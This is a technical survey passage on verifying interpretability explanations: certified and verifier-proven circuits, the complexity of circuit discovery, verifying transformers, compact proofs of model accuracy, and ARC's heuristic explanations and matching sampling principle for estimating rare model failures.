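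But these circuits are supposed to explain the network, which is nearly always wrong on ImageNet-A. If a circuit is right on 94% of the images and the network on 7%, they disagree on at least 87%, so the circuit is a poor predictor of the network's labels. By the usual test of faithfulness, the certified circuits do worse on ImageNet-A than the ordinary ones, whose 60% accuracy is closer to the network's 7%.

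The circuit may correctly identify the channels that carry evidence for a class, while the rest of the network overrides this evidence on difficult images. The circuit would then accurately describe part of the mechanism. We can't tell from the accuracy figures whether this is so, because each circuit is tested only on images from its own class, and a circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles.

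The ImageNet-O result suggests that something like this may be happening. According to the paper, this dataset contains images of objects outside the network's list of classes, so every label it can give is wrong. The 98% score must therefore count cases in which a circuit assigned its own class to an image of something else. Running each circuit on images from the other 99 classes would show how strongly it is biased towards its own class.

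The results for overlap are better, with some qualifications. When Anani and colleagues rediscovered each circuit from unusual images instead of ordinary ones, certified circuits generally matched their originals more closely than uncertified circuits did, with the largest improvements on OOD-CV and ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-O, both kinds varied widely. Anani and colleagues also ran the procedure with 40 random seeds and found an average overlap of 0.973. The seeds changed only which examples each run deleted, so this result shows that 1,000 runs are enough for a steady vote. It isn't comparable with Méloux and colleagues' bootstrap figures, because those came from changing the dataset.

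A strict vote can also discard parts that the network needs. Suppose a circuit needs at least one of two redundant edges to work, and the discovery method picks exactly one each time, choosing each edge half the time. Every circuit it finds works, but each edge gets 50% of the vote, so the certified circuit contains neither and fails. Bayat Makou and colleagues saw something similar in their largest Pythia model, where the connections common to all five conditions worked poorly on their own. They recommend keeping the connections that appear in most runs, a much lower threshold than 95%.

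## Proving that a circuit matches the network over a whole range of inputs

Hadad and colleagues, whose XOR network appeared earlier, prove limits on how far a circuit can differ from the network for every input in a continuous range, including inputs nobody has run. Anani and colleagues' certificates cover changes to the dataset that a discovery method uses, but they don't limit how far the resulting circuit can differ from the network on any input.

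The proofs come from a neural network verifier, a program that takes a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the range. Researchers mostly use verifiers to show that small changes to an image can't change a classifier's answer. Hadad and colleagues use one to compare a circuit with its network.

### One query for two networks

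Let $f_G$ be the network and $f_C$ the circuit, with every component outside the circuit set to zero. The analyst chooses some sample images, a distance $\varepsilon$ and a tolerance $\delta$. The circuit is input-robust if

$$\lVert f_C(z)-f_G(z)\rVert\le\delta$$

for every image $z$ within $\varepsilon$ of a sample. In the experiments, this means that each pixel value may change by up to $\varepsilon$, independently of the others.

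A verifier normally checks one network, so Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into a larger network with a shared input and two sets of outputs. They call this a siamese encoding. The verifier then checks whether the two sets of outputs differ by at most $\delta$.

A verifier can prove a much tighter bound on the difference between the circuit and the network by using the fact that both receive the same input. Suppose the network computes $2x$ and the circuit computes $2x+0.1$, for $x$ between 0 and 1. If the verifier bounds the two outputs separately, it gets a range of 0 to 2 for the network and 0.1 to 2.1 for the circuit, which only proves that they differ by at most 2.1. If it keeps both outputs as functions of the same $x$, it can subtract them and prove that they always differ by exactly 0.1.

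Most of the difficulty comes from the ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit whose input keeps the same sign throughout the range is linear there, so it doesn't loosen the bound. If the sign can change, the verifier encloses the unit's output between straight lines, which does loosen the bound. When the final bound is too loose to settle the question, the verifier can split the range into two cases, one for each sign, and bound each separately. The number of cases can double with every unit split, so Hadad and colleagues stopped each query after 45 seconds of splitting.

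Hadad and colleagues find a circuit with the familiar loop that tries to remove one component at a time, here from the last layer to the first. The loop removes a component only if the verifier proves that the circuit stays input-robust without it. If the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of time, the component stays. Every removal comes with a proof, so the final circuit is certain to be input-robust.

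### Circuits that fail near their own samples

Hadad and colleagues tried this on four small vision networks. Three classify images of everyday objects (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The fourth, TaxiNet, predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft from a picture of the runway. For each network, they drew at least 100 batches of three images and ran the loop twice on each batch, once using the verifier and once checking the tolerance only on the images themselves. They then used the verifier to check whether the circuits from the second method were also input-robust.

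| Network | $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ | Size, sampled → verified | Sampled circuits that held | Seconds, sampled → verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 72 filters | 0.015, 2 | 16.5 → 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 → 2,971 |
| MNIST, 34 neurons | 0.01, 2 | 12.6 → 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 → 612 |
| GTSRB, 48 filters | 0.001, 5 | 28.9 → 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 → 991 |
| TaxiNet, 8 filters | 0.005, 0.92 | 5.8 → 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 → 180 |

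All the verified circuits held, as the loop guarantees, and the experiment showed that they needed few extra components. Compared with the sampled circuit, a verified circuit on MNIST had on average 4.1 additional neurons and was missing 0.8. The input changes that broke the sampled circuits were also tiny, and on CIFAR-10 the altered images look almost identical to the originals.

The sampled method is a weak baseline, however, because it tests each circuit on only three images. A researcher who also tried a thousand slightly altered copies, or searched for the worst one, might have caught many of the failures in a few seconds. The experiment shows that agreement on three images is weak evidence of agreement on nearby images, but it doesn't measure how much a proof adds to a serious search for counterexamples.

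The proofs take a long time to compute. On CIFAR-10, the verified search took about 50 minutes per circuit, roughly 13,000 times as long as the sampled search. That is 41 seconds per filter, close to the time limit, so some filters may be in the circuit only because the verifier ran out of time.

### What the analyst chooses

Widening the range makes the certificate stronger and the circuit larger. On MNIST, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.005 to 0.05 increased the average verified circuit from 14.5 to 28.8 of 34 neurons, while the share of sampled circuits that held across the range fell from 46% to zero. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, TaxiNet's verified circuits kept an average of 7.9 of its 8 filters, so they explain very little about how the network works.

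The tolerances are loose. A change of 2 in one logit multiplies the odds of that class by about 7.4, and the change of 5 allowed on GTSRB multiplies them by about 148. TaxiNet's tolerance of 0.92 equals the network's typical error. Reducing the tolerance on MNIST from 3 to 0.5 increased the size of the verified circuits from 12.3 to 22.0 neurons.

For the classifiers, the main experiments compare only the logit of the correct class. A certified circuit could still give a different answer from the network, by keeping that logit within the tolerance but raising another class above it. Hadad and colleagues tried two other criteria on MNIST. When they required the correct class to keep half its original lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits met the criterion over the whole input range, and the circuits averaged 5.2 neurons. When they required all ten logits to stay within 4 of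 the network's, 6% did, and the average was 25.6 neurons. The failure rate of sampled circuits therefore depends heavily on the criterion.

### Every reachable value of the components left out

Input robustness fixes the components outside the circuit at zero, whereas patching robustness lets them take a range of values. A circuit is patching-robust if its output on each sample $x_j$ stays within $\delta$ of the network's when those components are set to the values they take on any single image in the chosen range.

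The encoding again has two branches, but now each has its own input. The first branch runs the full network on an image $z$ that can vary over the range. The second runs the circuit on the fixed sample, with every component outside the circuit set to its activation in the first branch. The verifier bounds the difference between the circuit's output and the network's ordinary output on the sample.

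Hadad and colleagues compared this with two usual methods, which set the left-out components to zero or to their average over 100 training images.

| Network | Zero: circuits that held | Average: circuits that held | Size, zero / average / verified | Verified search, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.1 / 64.1 / 65.6 | 5,409 |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 20.0 / 19.2 / 17.0 | 715 |
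| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 32.6 / 33.4 / 34.3 | 2,907 |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.8 / 5.4 / 5.4 | 176 |

These percentages exclude circuits on which the verifier timed out. On CIFAR-10 it timed out on 31% of circuits, so the true figure for zero patching could be between 32% and 63%. The CIFAR-10 circuits are also much larger than those in the first experiment, containing about 65 of 72 filters, partly because the tolerance is only 0.1.

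The verified MNIST circuits are smaller than the others, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the replacement activations come from images almost identical to the sample and barely differ from the activations they replace. In the extreme case, the circuit is empty and every activation comes from the nearby image, so the circuit's output is the network's own output on that image. If the network's output varies by less than $\delta$ over the range, the empty circuit is patching-robust. In a later experiment that required both kinds of robustness, one run ended with an empty circuit, and Hadad and colleagues excluded it.

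A patching certificate over a small range therefore partly measures how steady the network is. It doesn't show that the left-out components are irrelevant when their values come from a very different image, which interchange interventions do test.

### When a larger circuit is always at least as good

The XOR network showed that removing components one at a time can leave unnecessary ones behind. This can't happen if the test is monotonic, meaning that whenever a circuit passes, every circuit containing it passes too. Suppose the loop keeps a component because the current circuit fails without it. Any later circuit without that component would be part of the one that failed, so it would fail too. Going through the components once is therefore enough to reach a circuit that fails if any group of components is removed.

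Tests that set components to zero aren't always monotonic, as in the XOR network, but Hadad and colleagues prove that a combined test is monotonic under two conditions. The test uses an encoding with three branches to let the input $z$ vary over one range while the left-out components take their values from any image $z'$ in another. The first condition is that the range for $z'$ includes the range for $z$. The second is that if one image produces certain values in some components and another image produces certain values in the rest, a single image produces all of them together. When a component joins the circuit, its value comes from $z$ instead of $z'$. Under these conditions, the smaller circuit's test already included that value among the possible replacements, so if the smaller circuit passes, the larger one does too.

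The condition on combined values is much stronger than it looks. In a layered network, the first layer's activations determine the second's. A single image can therefore produce one image's first-layer activations and another's second-layer activations only if both images have the same second-layer activations. In all four of these networks, the components include whole successive layers, so the condition requires the later layers' activations to stay constant over the entire range. The theorem is correct, but it is hard to see how it could apply to the networks in the experiments.

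This weakens only the claim that the circuits can't be made smaller, since the loop certifies robustness with or without monotonicity. On MNIST, some of the loop's circuits were as small as a lower bound that Hadad and colleagues computed from blocking sets, but the proof of that bound also assumes monotonicity.

### A bound on the final error

In the convergence argument, a certificate of input robustness guarantees that the accumulated error $E_L$ is at most $\delta$ for every input in the range. Unlike the sampling bounds, which allow unseen failures and have a 5% chance of being wrong, the certificate rules out failures anywhere in the range unless the verifier itself has an error.

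The certificate doesn't bound the local errors, so it doesn't establish consistency. In the XOR network, node 1 alone would have a perfect certificate, even though the network also uses other nodes. The certificate also doesn't show that the circuit's steps are stable, because an early error might cancel later or remain below the tolerance on this range.

The same technique could in principle bound local errors instead of differences in final outputs. The paired network could use the alignment map to translate the network's activations before and after one step, apply the explanation's version of that step to the first translation, and compare the result with the second. A verifier would then bound $e_i$ for every input in the range, whereas researchers usually measure it only on a sample. The alignment map would have to be simple enough for the verifier to handle, and researchers would still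 have to justify their choice of map.

### Which circuit questions are hard

Verifying even a single circuit is NP-hard for ReLU networks, which means that no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size. Finding the right circuit adds a further difficulty. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses it for multilayer perceptrons. Each row below concerns a given network and, except in the second row, given inputs.

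| Question | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Is there a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the network's output? | NP-complete |
| Is there one that does so on every possible input? | Harder still ($\Sigma_2^p$-complete) |
| Can removing at most $u$ neurons change the output? | NP-complete |
| Can patching at most $k$ neurons produce another input's output? | NP-complete |
| Does the output survive the removal of any $k$ neurons from a set $H$? | coNP-complete, but feasible if $H$ is small |
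| Which neurons are active on one set of inputs and inactive on another? | Polynomial time |
| Find a working circuit and one neuron that it can't do without | Polynomial time |

The first two rows differ because their answers are not equally hard to check. Running a small circuit once on a particular image shows whether it works for that image. If the circuit is supposed to work on every input, even checking it may be intractable. NP-complete problems can be translated efficiently into logical formulas for SAT solvers, which often do well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues point out that, under standard assumptions, the problem of finding a circuit that works on every input can't be translated efficiently in this way.

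The search is still hard when it is restricted to shallow networks or small circuits. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of efficient approximation, so accepting a circuit close to the smallest size doesn't help either.

The problem in the last row of the table is easy because a simple search solves it. If the neurons are put in any order and removed from the front, the circuit works when none are removed and fails when all are, so at some point removing one more neuron breaks it. Repeatedly halving the search interval finds such a point in about seven tests for 72 components, whereas the removal loop needs 72. The resulting circuit may contain many unnecessary neurons, since the search guarantees only that one of them matters. Adolfi and colleagues think that popular methods such as ACDC give interesting results partly because they are good at finding circuits of this weaker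 kind.

The row about a set $H$ fits what happens in practice. Yavuz could test every subset of twelve neurons, but Wang and colleagues could try only some of the possible removals in their completeness test.

These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have a structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. Hadad and colleagues' method doesn't contradict the hardness results, because its loop doesn't guarantee the smallest circuit and its time limit leaves some proofs unfinished.

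### Verifiers and transformers

All four of Hadad and colleagues' networks are tiny, and none is a transformer. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, May 2026) described transformer verification as still "at a very early stage". Their method handles small sentiment classifiers, including TinyBERT, a compressed language model. It tries to prove that the classifier's answer stays the same when the vectors representing chosen words move a small distance.

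Attention causes much of the difficulty. An attention head compares a query vector from one position with key vectors from others by multiplying their entries, and both vectors can vary at once. Verifiers enclose each product between flat planes, and the slack in these bounds builds up through the layers. The final bound may then allow a wrong answer that the network never gives, which Liu and colleagues call a false alarm. Their method chooses between two planes, or searches for a better combination of them, and gave tighter results on most of 1,400 test problems. The softmax function, which turns the comparison scores into attention weights, adds more slack. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, derived the tightest bound on it that the ranges of the scores allow, and tested it on small attention models for images.

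Ataei (2026) came closer to the models that circuit researchers study by certifying individual attention heads of GPT-2 small in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*. Ataei proved that if the query can vary within a box, finding a head's exact worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens. The problem is tractable if the query is fixed.

Ataei also explains why bounding one operation at a time can give such loose bounds. Layer normalisation, which rescales a token's vector, computes the variance of its 768 entries. If the vector can move by a total distance $\rho$, that distance is shared among all the entries. A verifier that treats each entry separately lets every entry move by the full $\rho$ at once, so its bound on the quadratic part of the change in variance is 767 times too large.

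Ataei's method avoids much of this waste by bounding a whole head at once. When each token could move by 0.1% of its length, the bound exceeded the true worst case by at most 10% of the output's possible movement in every case tested, and by at most 1% in just over half of them. When tokens could move by 1%, the excess stayed within 10% in only 37% of cases. Computing a single bound took a median of 22 seconds for a head with five input tokens and 382 seconds for one with 13.

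To certify Wang and colleagues' circuit, researchers would have to bound the whole model and the circuit together, through every layer. A small continuous range is also probably wrong for text, because no word lies halfway between "Mary" and "John". A list of allowed substitutions is more natural, and Ataei shows how to find the exact worst case over such a list for one head. For a whole circuit, researchers can sometimes run every case, as with modular addition. For example, a sentence template with two different names drawn from a list of 100 has only 9,900 versions.

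## Using an explanation to prove a bound on the network's accuracy

Running a network on every possible input proves exactly how accurate it is, without any explanation of how it works. When there are too many inputs to run, a proof has to cover many of them at once, so it needs a reason why the network must answer all of them correctly. A correct explanation should supply such reasons and so make the proof shorter.

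*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) turned this idea into a way of grading explanations. Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that this number can't exceed the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Researchers use the explanation to design the program, but the argument doesn't assume that the explanation is right, so a mistaken explanation lowers the number but can't produce a false guarantee.

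Proofs of a bound on accuracy compare the network with the right answers over the whole range of inputs, whereas Hadad and colleagues' certificates compare a circuit with its network near a few samples. Gross and colleagues grade a proof by how close its bound comes to the true accuracy and by its length, which they measure by counting the arithmetic operations in the program that computes the bound.

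### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, identical except for their random seeds, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy is 99.92%.

The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so a number five below the largest gets about 1/480 as much attention as the largest. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses the head.

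The table shows what three levels of this understanding are worth.

| Proof | Accuracy proved | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also treat all small numbers alike | 70.2% | 2 million |

The first proof runs the network on all $64^4$ sequences, nearly 17 million of them. The second uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted average of what it copies. From this, Gross and colleagues prove that a mixture of distracting numbers can't do more harm than the worst of them alone. To cover (10, 3, 40, 7), the program checks sequences whose largest number is 40, whose last number is 7, and whose other numbers are all 10 or all 3. There are about 87,000 combinations of a largest, a last and a third number. The program also assumes the worst possible order instead of trying every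 order, which lowers the proven accuracy only slightly because order hardly matters.

The third proof groups all numbers at least a certain gap below the largest and assumes the most harmful effect any of them could have, instead of checking each third number separately. This works because these numbers get so little attention. However, the program has to count a sequence as wrong if it contains a number below the largest but inside the gap, although the network usually gets such sequences right. If the gap were always five, this alone would limit the bound to about 77%.

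Understanding the network matters more as the task grows. When the task is to find the largest of 20 numbers, running the network on every sequence would take about $2^{148}$ operations, or $2^{70}$ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The second method proves an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

Some differences between proofs come from algebra instead. Suppose a program needs the minimum of $f(x,y)+g(y,z)$, but trying every combination of the three variables would take too much computation. If it minimises the two terms separately, $y$ can take a different value in each. With $f=y$ and $g=z-y$, where $y$ runs from 0 to 63 and $z$ is 0 or 1, the separate minima add up to −63, although the true sum is never negative. The program can avoid this by moving the average of $g$ over $z$ into the first term. Without this trick, the bound in the last row of the table falls from 70.2%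 to 34.9%. In another proof, two ways of bounding the same leftover error gave 63.3% and 0.0003%. A bound therefore reflects both the quality of the explanation and the prover's ingenuity.

To separate the two, Gross and colleagues compared networks using the same proof method. Some of their proofs replace the head's attention scores with an approximation that depends only on the size of each number. The bound tended to be higher for networks that this approximation fitted better, but the relationship was loose ($R^2=0.41$ for the method with the clearest trend).

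### Errors that grow only in the bound

The table of attention scores is the product of four weight matrices. Its main component, which depends on the size of the number attended to, is about 620 times as strong as the next, so replacing the table with that component causes only a small error. Gross and colleagues tried to avoid multiplying the matrices by simplifying each one separately. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the error itself, so the bound on accuracy was trivial.

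If $A_1,\dots,A_4$ are the matrices and $\hat A_1,\dots,\hat A_4$ their simplified versions, the error is

$$A_1A_2A_3A_4-\hat A_1\hat A_2\hat A_3\hat A_4=\sum_{i=1}^{4}\hat A_1\cdots\hat A_{i-1}\,(A_i-\hat A_i)\,A_{i+1}\cdots A_4 .$$

This is the telescoping sum from Lax and Richtmyer's argument, with matrices in place of time steps. Each term contains one local error and three other matrices that may magnify it. A prover who knows only how much each matrix can magnify a vector has to assume that every error points in the direction the other matrices magnify most.

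The comparison with an unstable numerical scheme is close but not exact. In the centred scheme for the advection equation, the errors themselves grow. In Gross and colleagues' network the true error stays small and only the bound on it grows, so what they lost was the proof of stability. Lax and Richtmyer's condition concerns the norm of many steps together, $\|S^n\|$, which can be far smaller than the norm of one step raised to the same power, $\|S\|^n$. For example, let

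$$S=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&10\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Applying the matrix once can enlarge a vector about tenfold, so multiplying the norms for ten applications gives a bound of more than ten billion on the total enlargement. But ten applications actually shrink every vector to less than a fifth of its length. The prover can discover this by multiplying the matrices or by noticing their special form.

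Gross and colleagues multiplied the matrices out because they knew of no special form that would stop the errors from compounding. They speculate that for many networks no short, human-readable reason exists. Their example is also a very mild case because it involves only one attention head. A deep network would have many more steps over which a bound could grow.

### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

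*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used an explanation to bound the error of an MLP. The paper studied one-layer transformers that add two numbers modulo 59 using the pizza algorithm. Earlier work had described the MLP's inputs and outputs but confirmed its role only by running it on every input.

Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates an integral. In the notation used earlier for modular addition, where $a$ and $b$ are the inputs, $c$ is a possible answer and $w$ is a frequency, the integral is

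$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b)+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi=\tfrac23\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. Quadrature approximates an integral by adding up the areas of thin rectangles under the curve. In this network, each neuron acts as one rectangle. The rectangle's height is the value of the curve at the neuron's angle $\varphi_i$, and the neuron's weights set the width.

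The weights fit this account closely. Almost every neuron works mainly at one frequency. The formula requires the angle in a neuron's output weights to be twice the angle in its input weights. This relation held with an $R^2$ above 0.99 in the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely. The angles were also spread fairly evenly around the circle.

To bound the error, Yip and colleagues split ReLU into a linear half and a half that depends on the absolute value. The linear half has an integral of zero, and they could handle it exactly. The curve for the absolute-value half never has a slope above 2, so at any point in a rectangle it differs from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance to $\varphi_i$. This limit is the same for every $a$, $b$ and $c$, so one pass over the neurons covers all 3,481 pairs of inputs.

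If a frequency had $n$ evenly spaced neurons of equal weight, each rectangle would be $2\pi/n$ wide and the bounds would add up to

$$n\cdot 2\cdot\frac{(2\pi/n)^2}{4}=\frac{2\pi^2}{n}.$$

Doubling the number of neurons would halve the bound, as in a first-order numerical scheme. With 512 neurons shared equally among four frequencies, the bound would be about 18% of the integral's average size. For the real neurons, whose spacing and angles are imperfect, the bound was between 48% and 70%, while the actual error was 3–5%. Approximating the integral by zero would give an error of 100%, so the bound is informative, but it is 11 to 16 times the actual error. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to partial cancellation between errors in neighbouring rectangles, which they don't know how to calculate efficiently.

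The number of neurons here works like the step size in a numerical scheme, and few explanations have such a quantity. However, the network approximates the explanation, which is the exact integral, rather than the other way around. Wider networks would converge to the explanation if their neurons kept the right angles and filled the circle evenly. Nothing guarantees that training would produce such neurons, and Yip and colleagues trained networks of only one width. Stability is easy to establish here because all the neurons are in one layer and their contributions add up.

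The explanation doesn't fit every network. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with different seeds, and in 100 of them every neuron had matching input and output frequencies. Within those 100, they examined 358 combinations of network and frequency, and the actual errors were below 0.1 in 82% of the combinations.

The analysis also revealed a second mechanism. The network's scores fit the clock formula better than the pizza formula ($R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86), although it was supposed to be a pizza network. Most neurons also carry a weaker signal at twice their main frequency, and this weaker signal favours the right answer in exactly the cases where the pizza signal almost vanishes.

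### Two published explanations of the same networks

Proven bounds on accuracy helped settle a disagreement about how networks combine permutations. The network reads two of the 120 possible reorderings of five objects and has to output the result of performing one after the other. Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that such networks represent each reordering as a matrix and multiply the matrices. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that each neuron instead tests whether the result lies outside a particular coset, which is a set such as all reorderings that move the second object to fourth place. If it does, the neuron favours answers outside that coset.

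Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the matrices rearrange a small, fixed set of vectors, a structure missing from both earlier accounts. In the simplest case, the vectors are five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, and reordering the objects swaps these points among themselves. The network has neurons for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points. When all the pairs are present and balanced, the right answer's lead over the others is the same for every input, so running an idealised network once is enough to check all 14,400 pairs of reorderings.

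Wu and colleagues built such an idealised network from the weights of each real one and bounded how far the two networks' logits could differ. If the idealised network's lead on an input exceeds this bound, the real network must be right on that input too. They did the same with the coset explanation and tested both on 100 networks.

The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% every time. The new explanation gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, with an average of 50.4%. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. The time saving is modest because the task is small, and it would grow with the number of possible reorderings.

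The zero bounds don't show that the coset explanation is false. All 100 networks have the properties that Chughtai, Stander and their colleagues described, and the new explanation implies both. But the coset explanation doesn't specify how strongly a neuron responds when the result lies outside its set, or exactly how the neuron changes the scores. The proof has to assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves unspecified, and in that case every answer is wrong. Wu and colleagues add that their assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary, so a useless bound is only weak evidence against an explanation.

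Wu and colleagues learned more from their own failed proofs, which led them to discover that 45 of the networks departed from the new explanation, for example by missing pairs of points. The other 55 had an average bound of 91.7%, which accounts for the overall average of 50.4%, so the 45 contributed essentially nothing to it.

The interventions that Stander and colleagues had used to support the coset explanation did not expose the problem. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network for which the explanation could not be true, the results still favored it.

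### Whether a bound says anything about the mechanism

One can object that a proof of a network's accuracy doesn't certify how the network achieves that accuracy. The brute-force proof supports this objection, since it gives the tightest possible bound without using any explanation.

Defenders of the method reply that a proof has to be short as well as tight, and that this is hard to achieve without knowing the network's real structure. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) says that a bound better than trivial generally requires an explanation in terms of causes and mechanisms. Gross and colleagues offer some evidence: they counted the free parameters that each proof leaves unexplained, and shorter proofs tended to leave fewer. This is partly true by construction, though. For the brute-force proof, the count is the number of sequences times the number of possible outputs, so checking more cases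 increases both the count and the proof's length.

A better argument is that the prover can't ignore any part of the network. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as an ablation in which the unexplained parts take the most damaging values they could have, instead of zero or an average. In Hadad and colleagues' XOR network, node 1 alone passes the usual test because the test sets the other nodes to zero. A prover who explains only node 1 has to assume that the others could flip the output every time, so the accuracy bound is 0%. To prove a higher bound, the prover has to show that the other nodes cancel, a part of the mechanism that the small circuit omits.

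But a short proof of a tight bound can still rely on an explanation that gets the network's steps wrong. In the earlier example of adding 1 and 2 in the wrong order, a prover can show in one line that both orders give the same result, which gives a perfect bound for every input. Requiring a short proof rules out explanations that miss structure the proof needs, but it doesn't distinguish between procedures that are easy to prove equivalent.

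The method also requires a formal definition of the right answer. This is easy to write when the task is finding the largest of four numbers, but not for most tasks people give language models.

### Assuming that unexplained errors are unrelated

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' work, concluded from it that proofs won't scale to large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard because it requires a worst-case bound on every accidental interaction between parts. It is often hard to prove that there is no hidden pattern. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though nearly everyone expects it.

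ARC proposes heuristic explanations, which assume that there is no further pattern unless someone points one out. For example, 1,000 errors of size 0.01 with unknown signs add up to 10 in the worst case, but typically to about 0.3 if their signs are unrelated. The smaller figure is a better estimate but not a guarantee, and an analyst would have to revise it on learning that the signs match. Gabriel Wu used this approach to estimate the accuracy of the networks that find the largest number, and the estimates came much closer to the true values than the proved bounds did.

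When there is no proof, ARC suggests grading explanations by surprise accounting. The total surprise is the number of bits in the explanation's own choices plus the bits of surprise that remain given the explanation. ARC's example is an eight-input circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs "true" for all 256 input combinations.

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
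|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three quarters of the time, which leaves $256\log_2(4/3)$, or 106.25 bits. The last row is a complete explanation. One half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so their OR is always true.

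An analyst who chooses explanations by simplicity has to decide how much accuracy an extra component is worth. Surprise accounting addresses this problem by measuring both accuracy and complexity in bits, so a detail is worth including if it removes more surprise than it adds. The total still depends on what counts as a single choice.

### Matching the accuracy of sampling

ARC's *Competing with sampling*, which describes its work in 2025, describes a more concrete use for explanations. ARC wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, which may be too rare for random tests to detect. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Random testing would need around $10^{18}$ samples to find one catastrophe. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately, with a few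 million samples in all, and multiply the estimates.

ARC calls its central conjecture the matching sampling principle. Let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$, where $x$ is a random input and $c$ is a context, also chosen at random. The principle holds that every architecture has an estimator $G$, and every setting of the weights has an explanation $\pi$ no longer than a fixed multiple of $\theta$, such that for every tolerance $\varepsilon$:

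1. $G$ takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times.
2. Its average squared error is no larger than that of sampling:

$$\mathbb E_c\!\left[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb E_x M_\theta(c,x)\big)^2\right]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb E_c\!\left[\mathrm{Var}_x\,M_\theta(c,x)\right].$$

3. $G$ is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the squared error expected from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random outputs. ARC added the context $c$ because, without it, the explanation $\pi$ could just contain the network's average output, and $G$ could return it. Since $c$ is random and $\pi$ has to work for nearly all values of $c$, a list of answers would usually be too long.

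The third condition has no formal definition. Roughly, ARC means that $G$ has to deduce its estimate from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. Suppose $G$ has run the network on 100 of the $2^n$ inputs and got 1 each time. If the network's structure gives no reason to expect 1 on the other inputs, and the default estimate for them is zero, $G$ should output $100/2^n$, whereas a sampler would output 1. Without this condition, ordinary sampling would qualify, because it already satisfies the other two.

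ARC doesn't expect people to understand these explanations, which may be as large and obscure as the network. They need to be useful only to the estimator. The principle doesn't include a method for finding them, so ARC also has a stronger version in which a second algorithm builds the explanation during training, using an amount of compute comparable to training itself.

ARC aims only to match sampling on networks in general, because some have little structure to exploit. It expects an estimator that never does worse than sampling to do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure, but this is a further conjecture.

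The results ARC reported for 2025 mostly concern random objects, and ARC had not yet published them. It had an algorithm that is competitive with sampling at estimating how much of a sphere lies on the chosen side of several random planes, and it had extended this algorithm to random logical formulas and random matrices. For MLPs with random weights, it had an experimental demonstration and a proof sketch.

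The method for random MLPs approximates the cumulants of each layer's activations (their means, variances and higher-order correlations) from those of the previous layer. Like a numerical scheme, it has a refinement parameter, $d$, which is the highest order of cumulant it keeps. ARC chooses the largest $d$ for which $n^d$ is less than $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $n$ is the width of the network. With a width of 1,000 and a budget equal to ten million samples, $d$ is 2. Leaving out the higher-order cumulants causes an error at each layer, and the proof has to show that later layers don't magnify it too much.

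This scheme can fail after training. In a random network, the low-order cumulants contain most of the information, but training may make the higher-order ones so large that omitting them causes more than a small error. ARC therefore developed a different method for a two-layer network with a very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the second layer. ARC said it had made substantial progress on this case but had not solved it.

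In that post, transformers remain an open problem even with random weights. ARC expects recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step, to be much harder than MLPs. It thinks an algorithm for recurrent networks with random weights might be major progress towards the general principle.

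## Tests on networks whose mechanism is known

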